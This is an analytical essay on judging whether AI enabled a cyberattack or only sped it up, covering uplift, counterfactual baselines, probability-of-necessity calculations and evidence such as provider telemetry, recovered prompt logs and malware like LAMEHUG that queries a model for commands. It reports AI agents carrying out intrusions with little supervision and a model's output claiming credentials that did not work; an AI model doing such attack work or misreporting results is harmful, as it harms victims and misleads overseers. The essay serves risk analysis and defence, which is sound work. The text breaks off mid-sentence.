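# Judging whether AI enabled a cyberattack or only sped it up

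## The question and the terms it needs

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, steal from, disrupt or damage computer systems that belong to someone else. Attackers now use AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, for parts of this work. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) analyses more than 12,000 cases of attackers using AI or trying to, and lists examples from every stage of an attack. Such cases show that attackers use AI, but not how much difference it makes. Without AI, an attack might never have happened, might have come later or on a smaller scale, or might have gone ahead exactly as it did.

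An invented case shows why it is hard to see whether AI enabled an attack or only sped it up. Over two weeks, someone logs in to a freight company's network with an employee's stolen password, finds the server that holds the customer records, copies 40 gigabytes of them and demands money to keep them private. Suppose the attacker is a novice who bought the password from a criminal seller and had no idea what to do once it worked. He asked an AI model for help at every step, and without it he would have given up on the first evening. Suppose instead that the attacker is an expert who has robbed a dozen companies in the same way. She had an AI model write the small programs for searching and copying files. Without it, she would have written them herself and the job would have taken three weeks instead of two.

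The company's logs show the same login, commands and volume of stolen data whether the attacker was the novice or the expert, and the company's loss is the same. But the novice could not have carried out the breach without the AI, while the expert would have needed only one more week.

### The basic terms

Either version of the breach, had it really happened, would be an *AI-assisted incident*, meaning a real attack or attempted attack in which the attacker used an AI model for some part of the work. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers an attack in which the attacker used a chatbot only to correct the spelling of a ransom note, so the term does not imply that the AI mattered.

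*Uplift* is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with a stated alternative without it. The novice gained a great deal from his model compared with having no help at all, but perhaps much less compared with having a search engine and an experienced friend willing to help. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes an "uplift study" as a comparison between AI assistance and existing tools or other resources, such as search engines.

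The definition of uplift varies a little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the developer of the Claude models on abuse it found on its own service, defines uplift as the additional harm done with AI compared with without it, and looks for it in an operation's speed, scale and depth. Under a strict reading of that definition, the expert got no uplift, because the freight company would have lost the same records without AI. But AI saved her a week, which she can use to attack another company. Defining uplift by what the attacker achieves, including labour saved, counts that week.

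The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the attacker had not had the AI in question. We can stipulate it in an invented case, but nobody observes it in a real one. The expert's three-week version of the breach never took place, and "three weeks" is someone's estimate of what she can do.

The two main verdicts are *enabled* and *accelerated*. AI enabled an attack if, without it, this attacker would not have carried out this attack within a stated period. AI accelerated an attack if, without it, the attacker would still have carried out the same attack within that period, but later or with more labour. With a period of three months, AI enabled the novice's breach and accelerated the expert's. With a period of two weeks, it enabled both, so the period is part of the claim and the choice of comparison needs its own argument. If the expert would have finished on the same day with the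 same effort without AI, the AI made no difference and neither verdict applies. If she would have stolen only a tenth of the records without AI, the verdict depends on whether the analyst counts the smaller theft as the same attack.

The last of the basic terms is the *baseline*, the success, speed or scale expected of comparable attackers without the AI. Analysts can't observe the counterfactual for a single attacker, so they look at similar people instead. A controlled trial can measure the baseline directly, but a real incident has no control group. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the trial, 157 people were given cybersecurity challenges, and half of them had access to AI tools. The half without AI supplied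 the baseline. On the easiest of the trial's three complete attacks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. The estimates of uplift were mostly too uncertain to be statistically significant, so the gap between novices and technical participants is only a hint, but it is consistent with the example of the freight company's two attackers.

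### The stages of an attack

"The AI helped with the attack" is too coarse a finding to work with, because an attack is a sequence of quite different jobs. Security specialists call the sequence an attack chain. The version that Rodriguez and colleagues use comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin and has seven stages:

- **Reconnaissance:** the attacker studies the target, its staff and its systems.
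- **Weaponisation:** the attacker prepares the tool or file that will do the damage.
- **Delivery:** the attacker gets it to the victim, often by email.
- **Exploitation:** the attacker uses a weakness, in software or in a person's judgement, to gain a foothold.
- **Installation:** the attacker leaves something behind so that the foothold lasts.
- **Command and control:** the attacker steers the captured machines from outside.
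- **Actions on objectives:** the attacker does what the attack was for, such as stealing or destroying data.

Real attacks skip stages. Both of the freight company's attackers held a working password and had no need to send anyone a malicious file.

An attacker can use AI at any of these points. Rodriguez and colleagues list uses that include researching a target's infrastructure, writing more persuasive messages for business email fraud, and searching large stores of data for sensitive documents. They then analyze bottlenecks, the stages that present an attacker with significant hurdles. Whether a stage is a bottleneck depends on who is attacking. The novice reached his as soon as the password worked. The expert had none on this job, only a slow stretch, so the same help from the same model at the same stage had a very different effect.

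Analysts make finer distinctions with ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques built on real-world observations. A tactic is a goal, such as getting into a network, and an ATT&CK technique is an entry for one method of reaching it, such as an email with a malicious attachment. The catalogue lets analysts identify where in an attack AI was used and compare one period with another. For example, Anthropic reported in a June 2026 study that attackers' use of AI for account discovery, the search for valid accounts inside a network already breached, had risen by 8.9%, while AI-assisted phishing had fallen by 8.6%. The catalogue does not show how difficult a technique was for the person who used it, so a novice and an expert who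 used the same techniques would have identical lists.

A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI model can do, alone or with a person, under controlled conditions. Many evaluations are *capture-the-flag exercises*, hacking puzzles in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters.

### Who needs the answer

AI developers need this judgment to decide how closely to guard a model, and against whom. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's safety thresholds, includes a counterfactual test among its criteria for tracking a category of risk closely. The harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. In cybersecurity, one of the tracked categories, a model that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards against misuse before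 outside release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company had placed at Critical, with stronger safeguards for its release. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that a second model with that rating had gone only to a small group of vetted customers.

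Other developers write uplift into the threshold. Amazon's, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, requires "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker beyond what public research and tools already offer. Several firms use words like "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum concedes that this ambiguity leaves developers to exercise their own judgement. Real incidents could help make these words more specific. The case for safeguards that keep beginners from getting help is strong if most incidents resemble the novice's breach, but those safeguards address a smaller part of the problem if most resemble the expert's. The Forum also notes that the thresholds barely address highly skilled, well-resourced groups.

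In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its guidance on how quickly organisations should repair security flaws, setting limits from three days for the most dangerous to 60 days for the least urgent. Defense One (2026) quoted the agency as saying that AI services can help attackers find and exploit flaws. That is a judgement about uplift, and a three-day limit best fits the kind of uplift in which AI speeds up attacks that would have happened anyway. The evidence for such judgements rarely separates AI's effect from other causes. One of Defense One's interviewees attributed faster and more numerous attempted attacks on American government bodies and critical infrastructure to both AI-enabled speed and geopolitical tension. Regulators may also come to want figures for individual models. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report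 the uplift their models may provide.

Defenders have limited money and must choose which stage of an attack to make harder. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company can't decide what to buy from a model's high score on a puzzle. They separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the speed and scale of attacks. The distinction maps roughly onto enabled and accelerated, and it changes the risk forecast. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks risk down into the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm that follows. The novice adds one to the number of attackers, while the expert adds to the frequency if she spends her free week attacking another company. A defender who expects more novices will close the well-known holes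 that beginners find first, and one who expects faster experts will spend more on quick detection.

Finally, people who design capability evaluations want to know whether their tests predict what happens outside the laboratory. They can check this against real incidents only if someone can say what the AI contributed to each one.

### Who did it, and how much the AI did alone

In cybersecurity, "attribution" usually means naming the threat actor, the person or group behind an attack. That is a different question from uplift, though the two share evidence. Police could arrest the freight company's attacker, learn her name and nationality, and still not know whether she needed the AI. In a real case, Anthropic's report attributes an espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators and identifies two of them as undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. Most investigators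 never learn this much about an attacker. The details help, because a former intern at such a company probably had some skill already, but they don't show what the group could have done without AI. Anthropic holds that the reverse inference, from an operation's sophistication to who is behind it, is no longer reliable, because a lone individual with AI can now produce work that once pointed to a well-funded team.

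Autonomy is easy to confuse with uplift, because an AI that ran an attack by itself looks like the cause of it. The cases in Anthropic's report range from attackers who consulted Claude in conversation to groups of AI agents that worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. The company warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and says that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

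Autonomy also differs from uplift, because the share of the work an AI does in an attack doesn't measure how much the attacker needed it. If the expert in the invented breach has an AI agent do the whole job while she sleeps, the AI does nearly all the work, but without it she would still have robbed the company by hand a week later. A somewhat more competent novice might be able to do everything except one step, which neither a search engine nor anyone he knows can explain to him. If he asks the model a single question, gets a usable answer and carries on alone, the AI has contributed only a few sentences, but the breach would not have happened without them. Autonomy does affect scale, since one person with many agents can attack more companies at once than any expert could by hand.

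To judge an incident, an analyst first defines the comparison by deciding which AI to imagine removed, what the attacker would have in its place, and by what date the attack must have happened. She then establishes what the AI did. Next, she examines the available signs, which are the attacker's own skill, the novelty of the task, and the speed and scale of the attack, and compares them with a baseline from outside the case. Finally, she states her judgement and how uncertain it is.

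## Choosing the comparison: without which AI, and by when

"Without AI" can refer to several situations. Suppose the novice who robbed the freight company used a commercial chatbot. If its maker had closed his account, he could have opened one with a competitor within the hour. If every developer of frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, had turned him away, he could have downloaded an open-weight model. Developers publish these trained models for anyone to run on their own machine, and nobody can take them back. If there had been no AI models at all, he would still have had search engines, free hacking tools and criminal forums where people sell their help.

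The choice of comparison can greatly change the answer. In the table below, 100 attackers use one particular frontier model to try the same kind of breach. All the figures are invented.

| What the attackers lose | What they still have | Breaches that succeed | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 50 | 0 |
| The model they used | Rival frontier models, open-weight models, non-AI help | 48 | 2 |
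| All frontier models | Open-weight models, non-AI help | 42 | 8 |
| All AI | Search engines, public tools, hired help | 30 | 20 |

AI made the difference in 2, 8 or 20 of the 50 breaches, depending on which AI we assume the attackers lacked. The model's maker needs the figure of 2 to judge what blocking these accounts would achieve. A government considering rules for frontier developers needs the 8, and someone asking how much of a rise in cybercrime AI explains needs the 20.

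Published comparisons differ in the same way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the "existing tools" in its "net new" test. Its threshold for help with biological weapons also uses 2021, but its threshold for AI research compares a model's effect with the researchers' position in 2024. Its "High" threshold for cybersecurity refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a year.

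Uplift measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, grows as models improve. Amazon's threshold instead compares a model with whatever the public can already get, so the same model's uplift shrinks each time a good open-weight model appears. A company could correctly report large uplift on one measure and almost none on the other.

"Hired help" is the hardest item to specify, because it depends on the attacker's money and contacts. Anthropic says that a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that until recently required many skilled people. A state can usually find and pay those people, so AI may have saved it wages. A lone hacktivist probably can't, so without AI that campaign might not have happened at all.

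### Substitution between models

The model in use accounts for only 2 breaches in the table because its users can switch to another. Suppose the attackers had instead been spread across three equally good models. If any one provider had withdrawn its model, most of its users would have moved to the other two, and perhaps one or two breaches would have failed. The three separate contributions would add up to about five breaches, although removing all AI would have prevented 20. Every provider could therefore truthfully say that its own model hardly mattered, even though AI as a whole mattered a lot.

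An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of crediting one provider's model with everything the attacker gained from AI, because investigators often have records from only that provider.

Anthropic's cases offer some evidence of how easily real attackers can switch models. The hacktivist's software checked findings from different AI models against one another. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account, for several AI providers' services. Several operations used publicly available agent frameworks, or adaptations of them, which connect a model to hacking tools and organise its work. An attacker who loses access to one model still has that software. Another group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, so anyone who used that service in an attack could honestly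 name the wrong model afterwards.

There is also evidence on the other side. The group that stole keys from several providers tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. It evidently expected this model to offer something the others didn't. The theft of keys for existing models is weaker evidence of such a preference because, as Anthropic notes, stolen keys can also be resold, provide computing at someone else's expense and make the activity look like the owner's.

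All the cyber operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. As far as Anthropic could see, removing only Fable and Mythos would therefore have changed none of these operations. This doesn't establish whether the attackers could have replaced the models they did use, or whether Fable and Mythos would have helped them.

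### What counts as the same attack

An analyst also has to say what would not have happened without the AI, which could be any attack at all by this person, an attack on this victim, or an attack on this scale.

Suppose that without AI the expert would have had time for only one robbery that month, and would have chosen a shipping firm over the freight company. With AI, she robbed both. AI made no difference to the broad outcome, that she robbed someone that month, but it enabled the narrow one, that she robbed the freight company that month. A police force that counts active criminals might care about the broad outcome, while the freight company's insurer cares about the narrow one.

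One of Anthropic's cases raises the same problem. The Russian-speaking group had a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial platforms before it turned to the AI industry. Once it found an approach that worked, it tried it, with small changes, on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Given that history, the group would probably have attacked somebody without AI, but it is much less clear whether it could have attacked thirty companies in four days.

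Murray and colleagues have useful names for three of the outcomes that analysts confuse. Efficacy uplift is an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks that attackers can launch, and target uplift is a greater ability to go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. An attacker can get one without the others. If AI lets someone make 40 attempts a year instead of 10, and one attempt in ten succeeds either way, her successful attacks rise from one to four although her chance of success in any single attack hasn't changed. (The figures are invented.)

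AI looks more necessary as the description of the outcome becomes more detailed. OpenAI's "net new" test, for example, mentions scale, attacker and cost, although the company applies it only to very severe harms. In the freight company case, the expert could have carried out "a theft of customer records" without AI, but not "a theft of customer records for two weeks' work", because she would have needed three. With enough detail, AI enabled every attack in which anyone used it, since nobody would have typed exactly the same commands without it. The remedy is to describe the outcome by features that matter to whoever will use the judgement, before looking at what the AI did.

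The outcome can also be a whole kind of attack. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. This resembles the distinction between accelerated and enabled, but it concerns what anyone in the world can do. AI enabled the novice's attack, but that kind of attack already existed, since thieves had long demanded money for stolen data.

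### What Anthropic's definition leaves open

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as extra harm seen through speed, scale and depth. This definition requires a comparison but leaves most of the choices above to the analyst.

The report doesn't specify which AI to remove from the comparison. It comes from one provider and describes the use of that provider's models, so "without AI" could mean without Claude or without any model. Its closest thing to a baseline is a remark that the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators "even just a year ago". But the cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, and attackers already had capable models a year before that. In March and August 2025, Anthropic published reports on the misuse of Claude. The remark therefore compares newer AI, and newer software around it, with older AI. Compared with a world without AI, the difference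 should be at least as large, but nobody has measured it.

It is also unclear which outcome to compare. Anthropic first describes uplift as a "capability boost" and then as additional harm, but an attacker may become far more capable and still be caught before harming anyone. Greater speed, scale or depth doesn't establish additional harm either, because an attack can be faster without being more harmful.

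Anthropic reports that one intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The uplift is the difference between that time and how long the same intruder would have taken without AI, but Anthropic gives no figure for the time without AI.

The cases are still useful, but a reader who wants a verdict has to complete the claim so that someone could gather evidence for or against it. For example, the hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. A complete claim about that campaign might be: "With search engines and public tools but no AI of any kind, this person would have got into fewer than 14 of these organisations within three months."

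### The probability of necessity

Once the analyst has specified the AI, the outcome and the period, whether AI enabled a given attack is a yes-or-no question, but nobody can observe the answer. People can sometimes measure how often attackers succeed with AI and without it. *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows how much we can infer from those rates.

The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the probability that an attack that succeeded with AI would have failed without it. This is the probability that AI enabled a successful attack, provided that "succeeded" means "succeeded within the stated period" and an attack that nobody attempts counts as a failure.

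Write p1 for the success rate with AI and p0 for the rate without it. Suppose also that AI use is as good as random, meaning that the attackers who have AI are otherwise no different from those who don't. The probability of necessity then lies between

max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) and min(1, (1 − p0)/p1).

An invented case with p1 = 0.5 and p0 = 0.3 shows where these limits come from. Of 100 attackers, 50 would succeed with AI and 30 would succeed without it. The rates don't show how many attackers are in both groups. At one extreme, all 30 who would succeed without AI would also succeed with it, so AI was necessary for the other 20 of the 50 successes, or 40%. At the other extreme, the groups don't overlap, so AI was necessary for all 50 successes and would also have made the 30 who could succeed alone fail. The probability of necessity is therefore between 40% and 100%.

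In a second invented case, p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.6, so of 100 attackers, 90 would succeed with AI and 60 without it. Between 50 and 60 attackers must be in both groups, because there are only 100 attackers in total and the smaller group has 60. AI was therefore necessary for 30 to 40 of the 90 successes, or 33% to 44%.

The difference in success rates is larger in the second case, 30 percentage points against 20, but the probability of necessity is at most 44% because so many of these attackers would have succeeded without AI. If all we know about an attack is that it came from this group and succeeded with AI, "AI enabled it" is more likely to be wrong than right. In the first case the range runs from below 50% to well above it, so we can't tell from the rates which verdict is more probable. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often held a defendant responsible for an illness when exposure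 more than doubles the risk. On their assumptions, a doubling guarantees that the probability of necessity is at least 50%, but the true value can exceed 50% with a smaller increase.

The lower limit is exact when AI never turns a success into a failure, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. In the first case, everyone who would have succeeded alone would then also succeed with AI, so the 30 all belong to the 50 and the answer is exactly 40%. The assumption is reasonable for most attackers, who can ignore bad advice, but it can fail. An attacker can set off an alarm by following a model's confident but wrong answer. A provider can also notice what an attacker is doing. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation it describes, and some of those attackers might have gone further without using its service. If such cases are rare, the true value is only slightly above the lower limit.

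Knowing more about the attackers can also narrow the range. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derive tighter limits from measured characteristics of the cases. Suppose that half of the 100 attackers in the first case are novices and half are experts. With AI, 20% of the novices and 80% of the experts succeed; without it, none of the novices and 60% of the experts do. The overall rates are still 50% and 30%. But AI was plainly necessary for all 10 successful novices, and the formula puts the figure for the 40 successful experts between 25% and 50%. The range for the whole group shrinks from 40–100% to 40–60%. More importantly, an analyst who learns that a particular attacker was a novice can go from "40% to 100%" to near certainty. (These figures are invented too.)

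The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark doubt that figures for a population can prove what caused one person's illness, since they can't account for everything specific to that person. Tian and Pearl reply that if every relevant detail were included, the probability of causation would always be zero or one. They think the legal phrase "more probable than not" means that courts should use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. The same rule suits an analyst who knows that an attacker was a novice but knows nothing about his friends or his patience.

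A high probability of necessity doesn't make AI the main cause. The novice needed the stolen password just as much as he needed the model, so the probability is 100% for both. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes the same thing in medicine. Among people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, the shares of lung cancer due to each add up to more than 100%. If one report attributes 60% of a set of breaches to AI and another attributes 70% of the same set to stolen passwords, both can be correct.

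### When attackers choose to use AI

Outside a randomized trial, attackers choose whether to use AI, and their reasons may be related to how well they would do without it. If so, comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't can be badly misleading.

In another invented population, 100 attackers use AI and 50 succeed, while 100 don't use it and 30 succeed. The simple calculation again gives 40%. But suppose the users are mainly beginners who turned to AI because they needed it, and only 10 of the 100 would have succeeded without it. If AI never hinders anyone, it was necessary for 40 of their 50 successes, or 80%. If the users are instead mainly experts who like new tools, and 45 of the 100 would have succeeded without AI, the figure is 10%. The observed success rates are the same in both cases. Tian and Pearl give a correction for this bias, but it requires the rate at which the whole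 population would succeed without AI, and observing attackers who chose for themselves whether to use AI doesn't reveal that rate.

Their invented lawsuit, over a man who died after choosing to take a drug, also shows how large the error can be. In a randomised trial, 16 in every 1,000 people who received the drug died, compared with 14 in every 1,000 who did not, so the simple calculation attributes only 12.5% of deaths among recipients to the drug. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. The trial implies that in a population of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, 28 people would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users account for all 28 of those deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%, even though the lower death rate among users makes the drug look protective.

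This happens because the terminally ill patients in the example avoid the drug. Attackers who can succeed without AI might likewise avoid it, perhaps because they don't want a provider to see what they are doing. If so, AI could have been necessary for nearly all the successful attacks that involved it, even if a trial found only a small effect.

Combining a trial with field observations in this way works only if both describe the same population. A cybersecurity trial recruits volunteers rather than criminals, and people who count incidents rarely see failed attempts, so analysts should be careful when using measured success rates to fill in missing data.

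The lawsuit also shows a risk in using past incidents to decide whether to release a model. The drug caused every death among those who chose it, but it would have killed at most 3.1% of the surviving non-users if they had taken it. Tian and Pearl call this share the probability of sufficiency. Similarly, AI could have been necessary for every successful attack that involved it and still be of little help to most people who haven't tried it yet.

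### Extra attacks and hastened attacks

So far we have treated every attack as either succeeding or failing within the period, which leaves out attacks that AI only made happen sooner. Greenland and Robins found a similar confusion among epidemiologists, who used one term, "attributable fraction", for different quantities.

In one example, the question is what share of leukaemia cases among soldiers exposed to a nuclear test is attributable to radiation. For some patients, the radiation made no difference. Others fell ill earlier because of it but would have developed leukaemia by the end of the study anyway. The rest would not have become ill by then without it. The *excess fraction* counts only this last group. The *etiologic fraction* counts the last two groups, because radiation contributed to the disease in both.

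Greenland and Robins's scheme corresponds closely to the terms used here for cyberattacks. AI enabled the excess cases, and it accelerated those that would have happened without it later in the period. The two differ only when AI saves an attacker effort but the attack happens on the same day, which counts as accelerated here but as unaffected in their scheme.

Good data can be enough to calculate the excess fraction but not the etiologic fraction. In the leukaemia example, 24 exposed soldiers fall ill within 20 years, when we would expect 18. If the radiation caused six new cases and didn't affect the others, both fractions are 25%. But the radiation may instead have brought leukaemia forward by five years in everyone who was going to get it, which moved six cases from after the end of the study to before it. The excess fraction is still 25%, but the etiologic fraction is 100% because the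 radiation harmed all 24 patients. Greenland and Robins stress that a larger study wouldn't help. We could only decide between the two explanations if we knew how radiation causes leukaemia.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of 100 attackers succeed within a year with AI and 45 would succeed without it. Then at least 15 of the 60 successes (25%) would not have happened within the year without AI, and exactly 15 if AI never hinders anyone. In that case, the other 45 attackers would have succeeded within the year anyway, and AI may have saved each of them months or done nothing for them. If an analyst reports that "AI accounted for a quarter of successful attacks", AI may have helped only 15 attackers or sped up all 60 attacks.

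### Moving the cut-off date

If AI sped up all 60 attacks, the share that counts as enabled by AI depends on the cutoff date the analyst chooses. Suppose that, in a group of 100 attackers, five succeed with AI each month for a year, and each would have succeeded exactly three months later without it. The other 40 never succeed. The table shows the results for this hypothetical group.

| Cut-off | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Extra successes | Share that AI enabled |
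|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 6 months | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 12 months | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 15 months | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0% |

In every row, AI saves each successful attacker three months. An attacker who broke in during month 11, for example, would otherwise have done so in month 14. AI accelerated her attack if the cut-off is 15 months, but it enabled the same attack if the cut-off is 12 months, because without AI she would not have broken in by then.

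A very long period has the opposite effect. Given five years, even the novice might have taken a course and robbed the freight company without AI. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies, which was always fatal at the time. Over the 120 years after infection, rabies caused no excess deaths, because they would all have died by then anyway.

Dropping the cut-off and asking only whether AI contributed also fails, because the answer doesn't show how much time AI saved. In another of their examples, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell hits his trench. The bullet caused his death whether he would otherwise have lived ten more seconds or seventy more years, so the etiologic fraction can't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, "AI accelerated this attack" could mean that it saved the attacker an afternoon or a year.

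Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring it directly, for instance as average years of life lost. They note that a good comparison group is enough to estimate such an average, whereas the etiologic fraction needs strong assumptions about how the cause works. For the group in the table, the corresponding average is three months per successful attack, whatever the cut-off. For attackers like the novice who would have given up for good, the number of extra attacks is a better measure than the average delay.

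Sometimes the situation sets a deadline, as when a victim is about to repair the flaw that an attacker needs. Greenland and Robins give a medical equivalent. In a study of whether a drug affects deaths during childbirth, what matters is whether a death occurs before the delivery ends, so the excess fraction is the right measure. If there is no natural deadline, analysts should choose the period based on the decision that their judgement will inform, and state it with their verdict.

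Whether releasing a model would enable an attack or only accelerate it can depend on how soon attackers could get a substitute. Suppose a company withholds a model, and eight months later someone releases an open-weight model that is just as good at helping attackers. An attacker who needs that level of help has to wait for the second model. Releasing the first would have enabled his attack if we judge over six months, but only accelerated it if we judge over two years. The company can't prevent the attack by withholding its model, but it can give defenders eight months to prepare. Whether that outweighs the drawbacks of withholding the model depends on what defenders can do in that time.

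## Establishing what the AI did in an attack

After choosing the comparison, the analyst has to find out which parts of the attack the AI carried out. The victim's logs rarely show this, because a command looks the same whether a person or a model issued it. The evidence usually comes from other sources, and some are much better than others.

### Provider telemetry

The most direct evidence is *provider telemetry*, an AI company's records of what an account asked its model and what the model did. An analyst can read the attacker's requests in order, see which tasks he gave the model, and notice what he didn't understand. If the model worked as an agent, the records also contain the commands it issued.

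An AI company's telemetry leaves out anything the attacker did by hand, with ordinary hacking tools, or with another company's model. Investigators also need to check it against the victim's systems, because a model's output can record a success that never happened. In a 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's output described obtaining credentials that did not work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

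Only the provider holds these records, and outsiders usually see a summary of cases the provider has picked. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has any telemetry.

### Material from attackers' machines

Coding assistants often store a history of prompts on the computer where they run. Researchers at the networking company Cisco collected many of these histories for Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*. Hackers had accidentally exposed the histories online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

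These logs can show what the attacker contributed as well as what the AI did. One man ran a bulk-mail operation and left almost all the programming to the AI. Cisco Talos judged him intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but only novice to intermediate as a developer.

Recovered logs can also cover several providers. Researchers at OALABS, a security research group, analysed more than 1,000 sessions from a server that an attacker had taken over. He had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex there, so neither company's telemetry would have covered all of his work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying he often gave vague prompts and let Claude fill in the gaps.

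But the files can be incomplete. Cisco Talos recovered the standing instructions that one French-speaking operator had written for his AI, along with his tools and their output, but no conversation with the AI. The mail operator's logs show that the AI wrote messages for a campaign, but not that anyone sent them.

This evidence is available only to whoever finds the files, and finding them takes luck. *How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex* recounts that in the OALABS case, the attacker left his logs behind and the server's operator discovered them. Attackers who delete their logs are missing from such collections. If they are also more skilled, the recovered logs will make AI look more necessary to attackers in general than it is.

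### Malware that calls a model

Some malicious programs contact an AI model while running on the victim's computer. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes one called LAMEHUG, which sends prompts to a model over the internet and carries out the commands it gets back. The prompts are in the program's code, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it uses AI. Splunk's analysts intercepted the model's replies and used them to reconstruct the commands.

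This is excellent evidence about one stage of an attack, but it doesn't show whether AI helped write the program or choose the victims. The replies are also less certain than the prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently at another time. LAMEHUG's commands used standard Windows utilities to gather information about the computer. A programmer could have written such commands directly into the malware, so there is little sign of uplift even though the evidence of AI use is conclusive.

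### Statements by attackers

An attacker's testimony is the only evidence that can directly address what he would have done without the AI, because an investigator can ask him. His answer is still a guess, and he may have reasons to distort it. The novice who robbed the freight company might exaggerate the chatbot's role in court to seem less to blame, or leave it out on a criminal forum to seem more skilled.

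Police and prosecutors hold most of this evidence until a trial, when a court can compare a confession with the defendant's devices. But a court can convict someone of a break-in without deciding who or what wrote the commands. Boasts outside court deserve less trust. For example, one extortion group said it could control the electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as the group's claim.

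### Traces of style in code

Often the only evidence of what the AI did is the code. On 3 June 2026, an intruder used stolen credentials to log in to a company's Windows server and, within minutes, ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. The script was in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows. The security company Huntress reconstructed the script from the victim's logs and published its analysis in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*.

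Huntress had no prompts and no account records, so it inferred the AI's role from the style:

- The title called the script "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggested that someone had repeatedly pasted errors into a chatbot and asked for corrections.
- The code still contained an example server name that the attacker should have replaced with a real one.
- It tried five ways of finding the network's main directory server, where a human programmer would normally choose one or two.
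- It printed messages in several colours and produced a polished web page summarising the data it had collected.

AI is the most likely explanation for the script, but Huntress goes too far in calling it "undeniably" AI-generated. People left placeholders in copied code and gave scripts boastful titles long before chatbots existed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another security company, Volexity, which was more careful about a different group. Volexity had high confidence that the group used language models only because several signs pointed the same way, and it warned that no single sign could be conclusive.

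Even if AI wrote the PowerShell script, the script's style doesn't show which model wrote it, or whether this intruder prompted the model or got the script from someone else. It also doesn't show that he needed the script. Existing tools can map a network in the same way, and Huntress says that AI wasn't "changing the game" in this incident. The script may have helped him avoid detection, because security software recognises the existing tools but had never seen this script. To count that as uplift, an analyst would need evidence that this victim's software would have stopped a familiar tool.

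Outsiders can check stylistic evidence, unlike telemetry. Huntress published the whole script, so anyone can check the company's interpretation against it. But a lack of AI style proves little, because attackers can remove the signs. Anthropic found that people running propaganda campaigns asked Claude to remove signs of automated writing from their articles, and an attacker could do the same with code.

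### What a public record of incidents contains

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database at hackingincidents.ai, collects published reports of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 incidents, in three grades:

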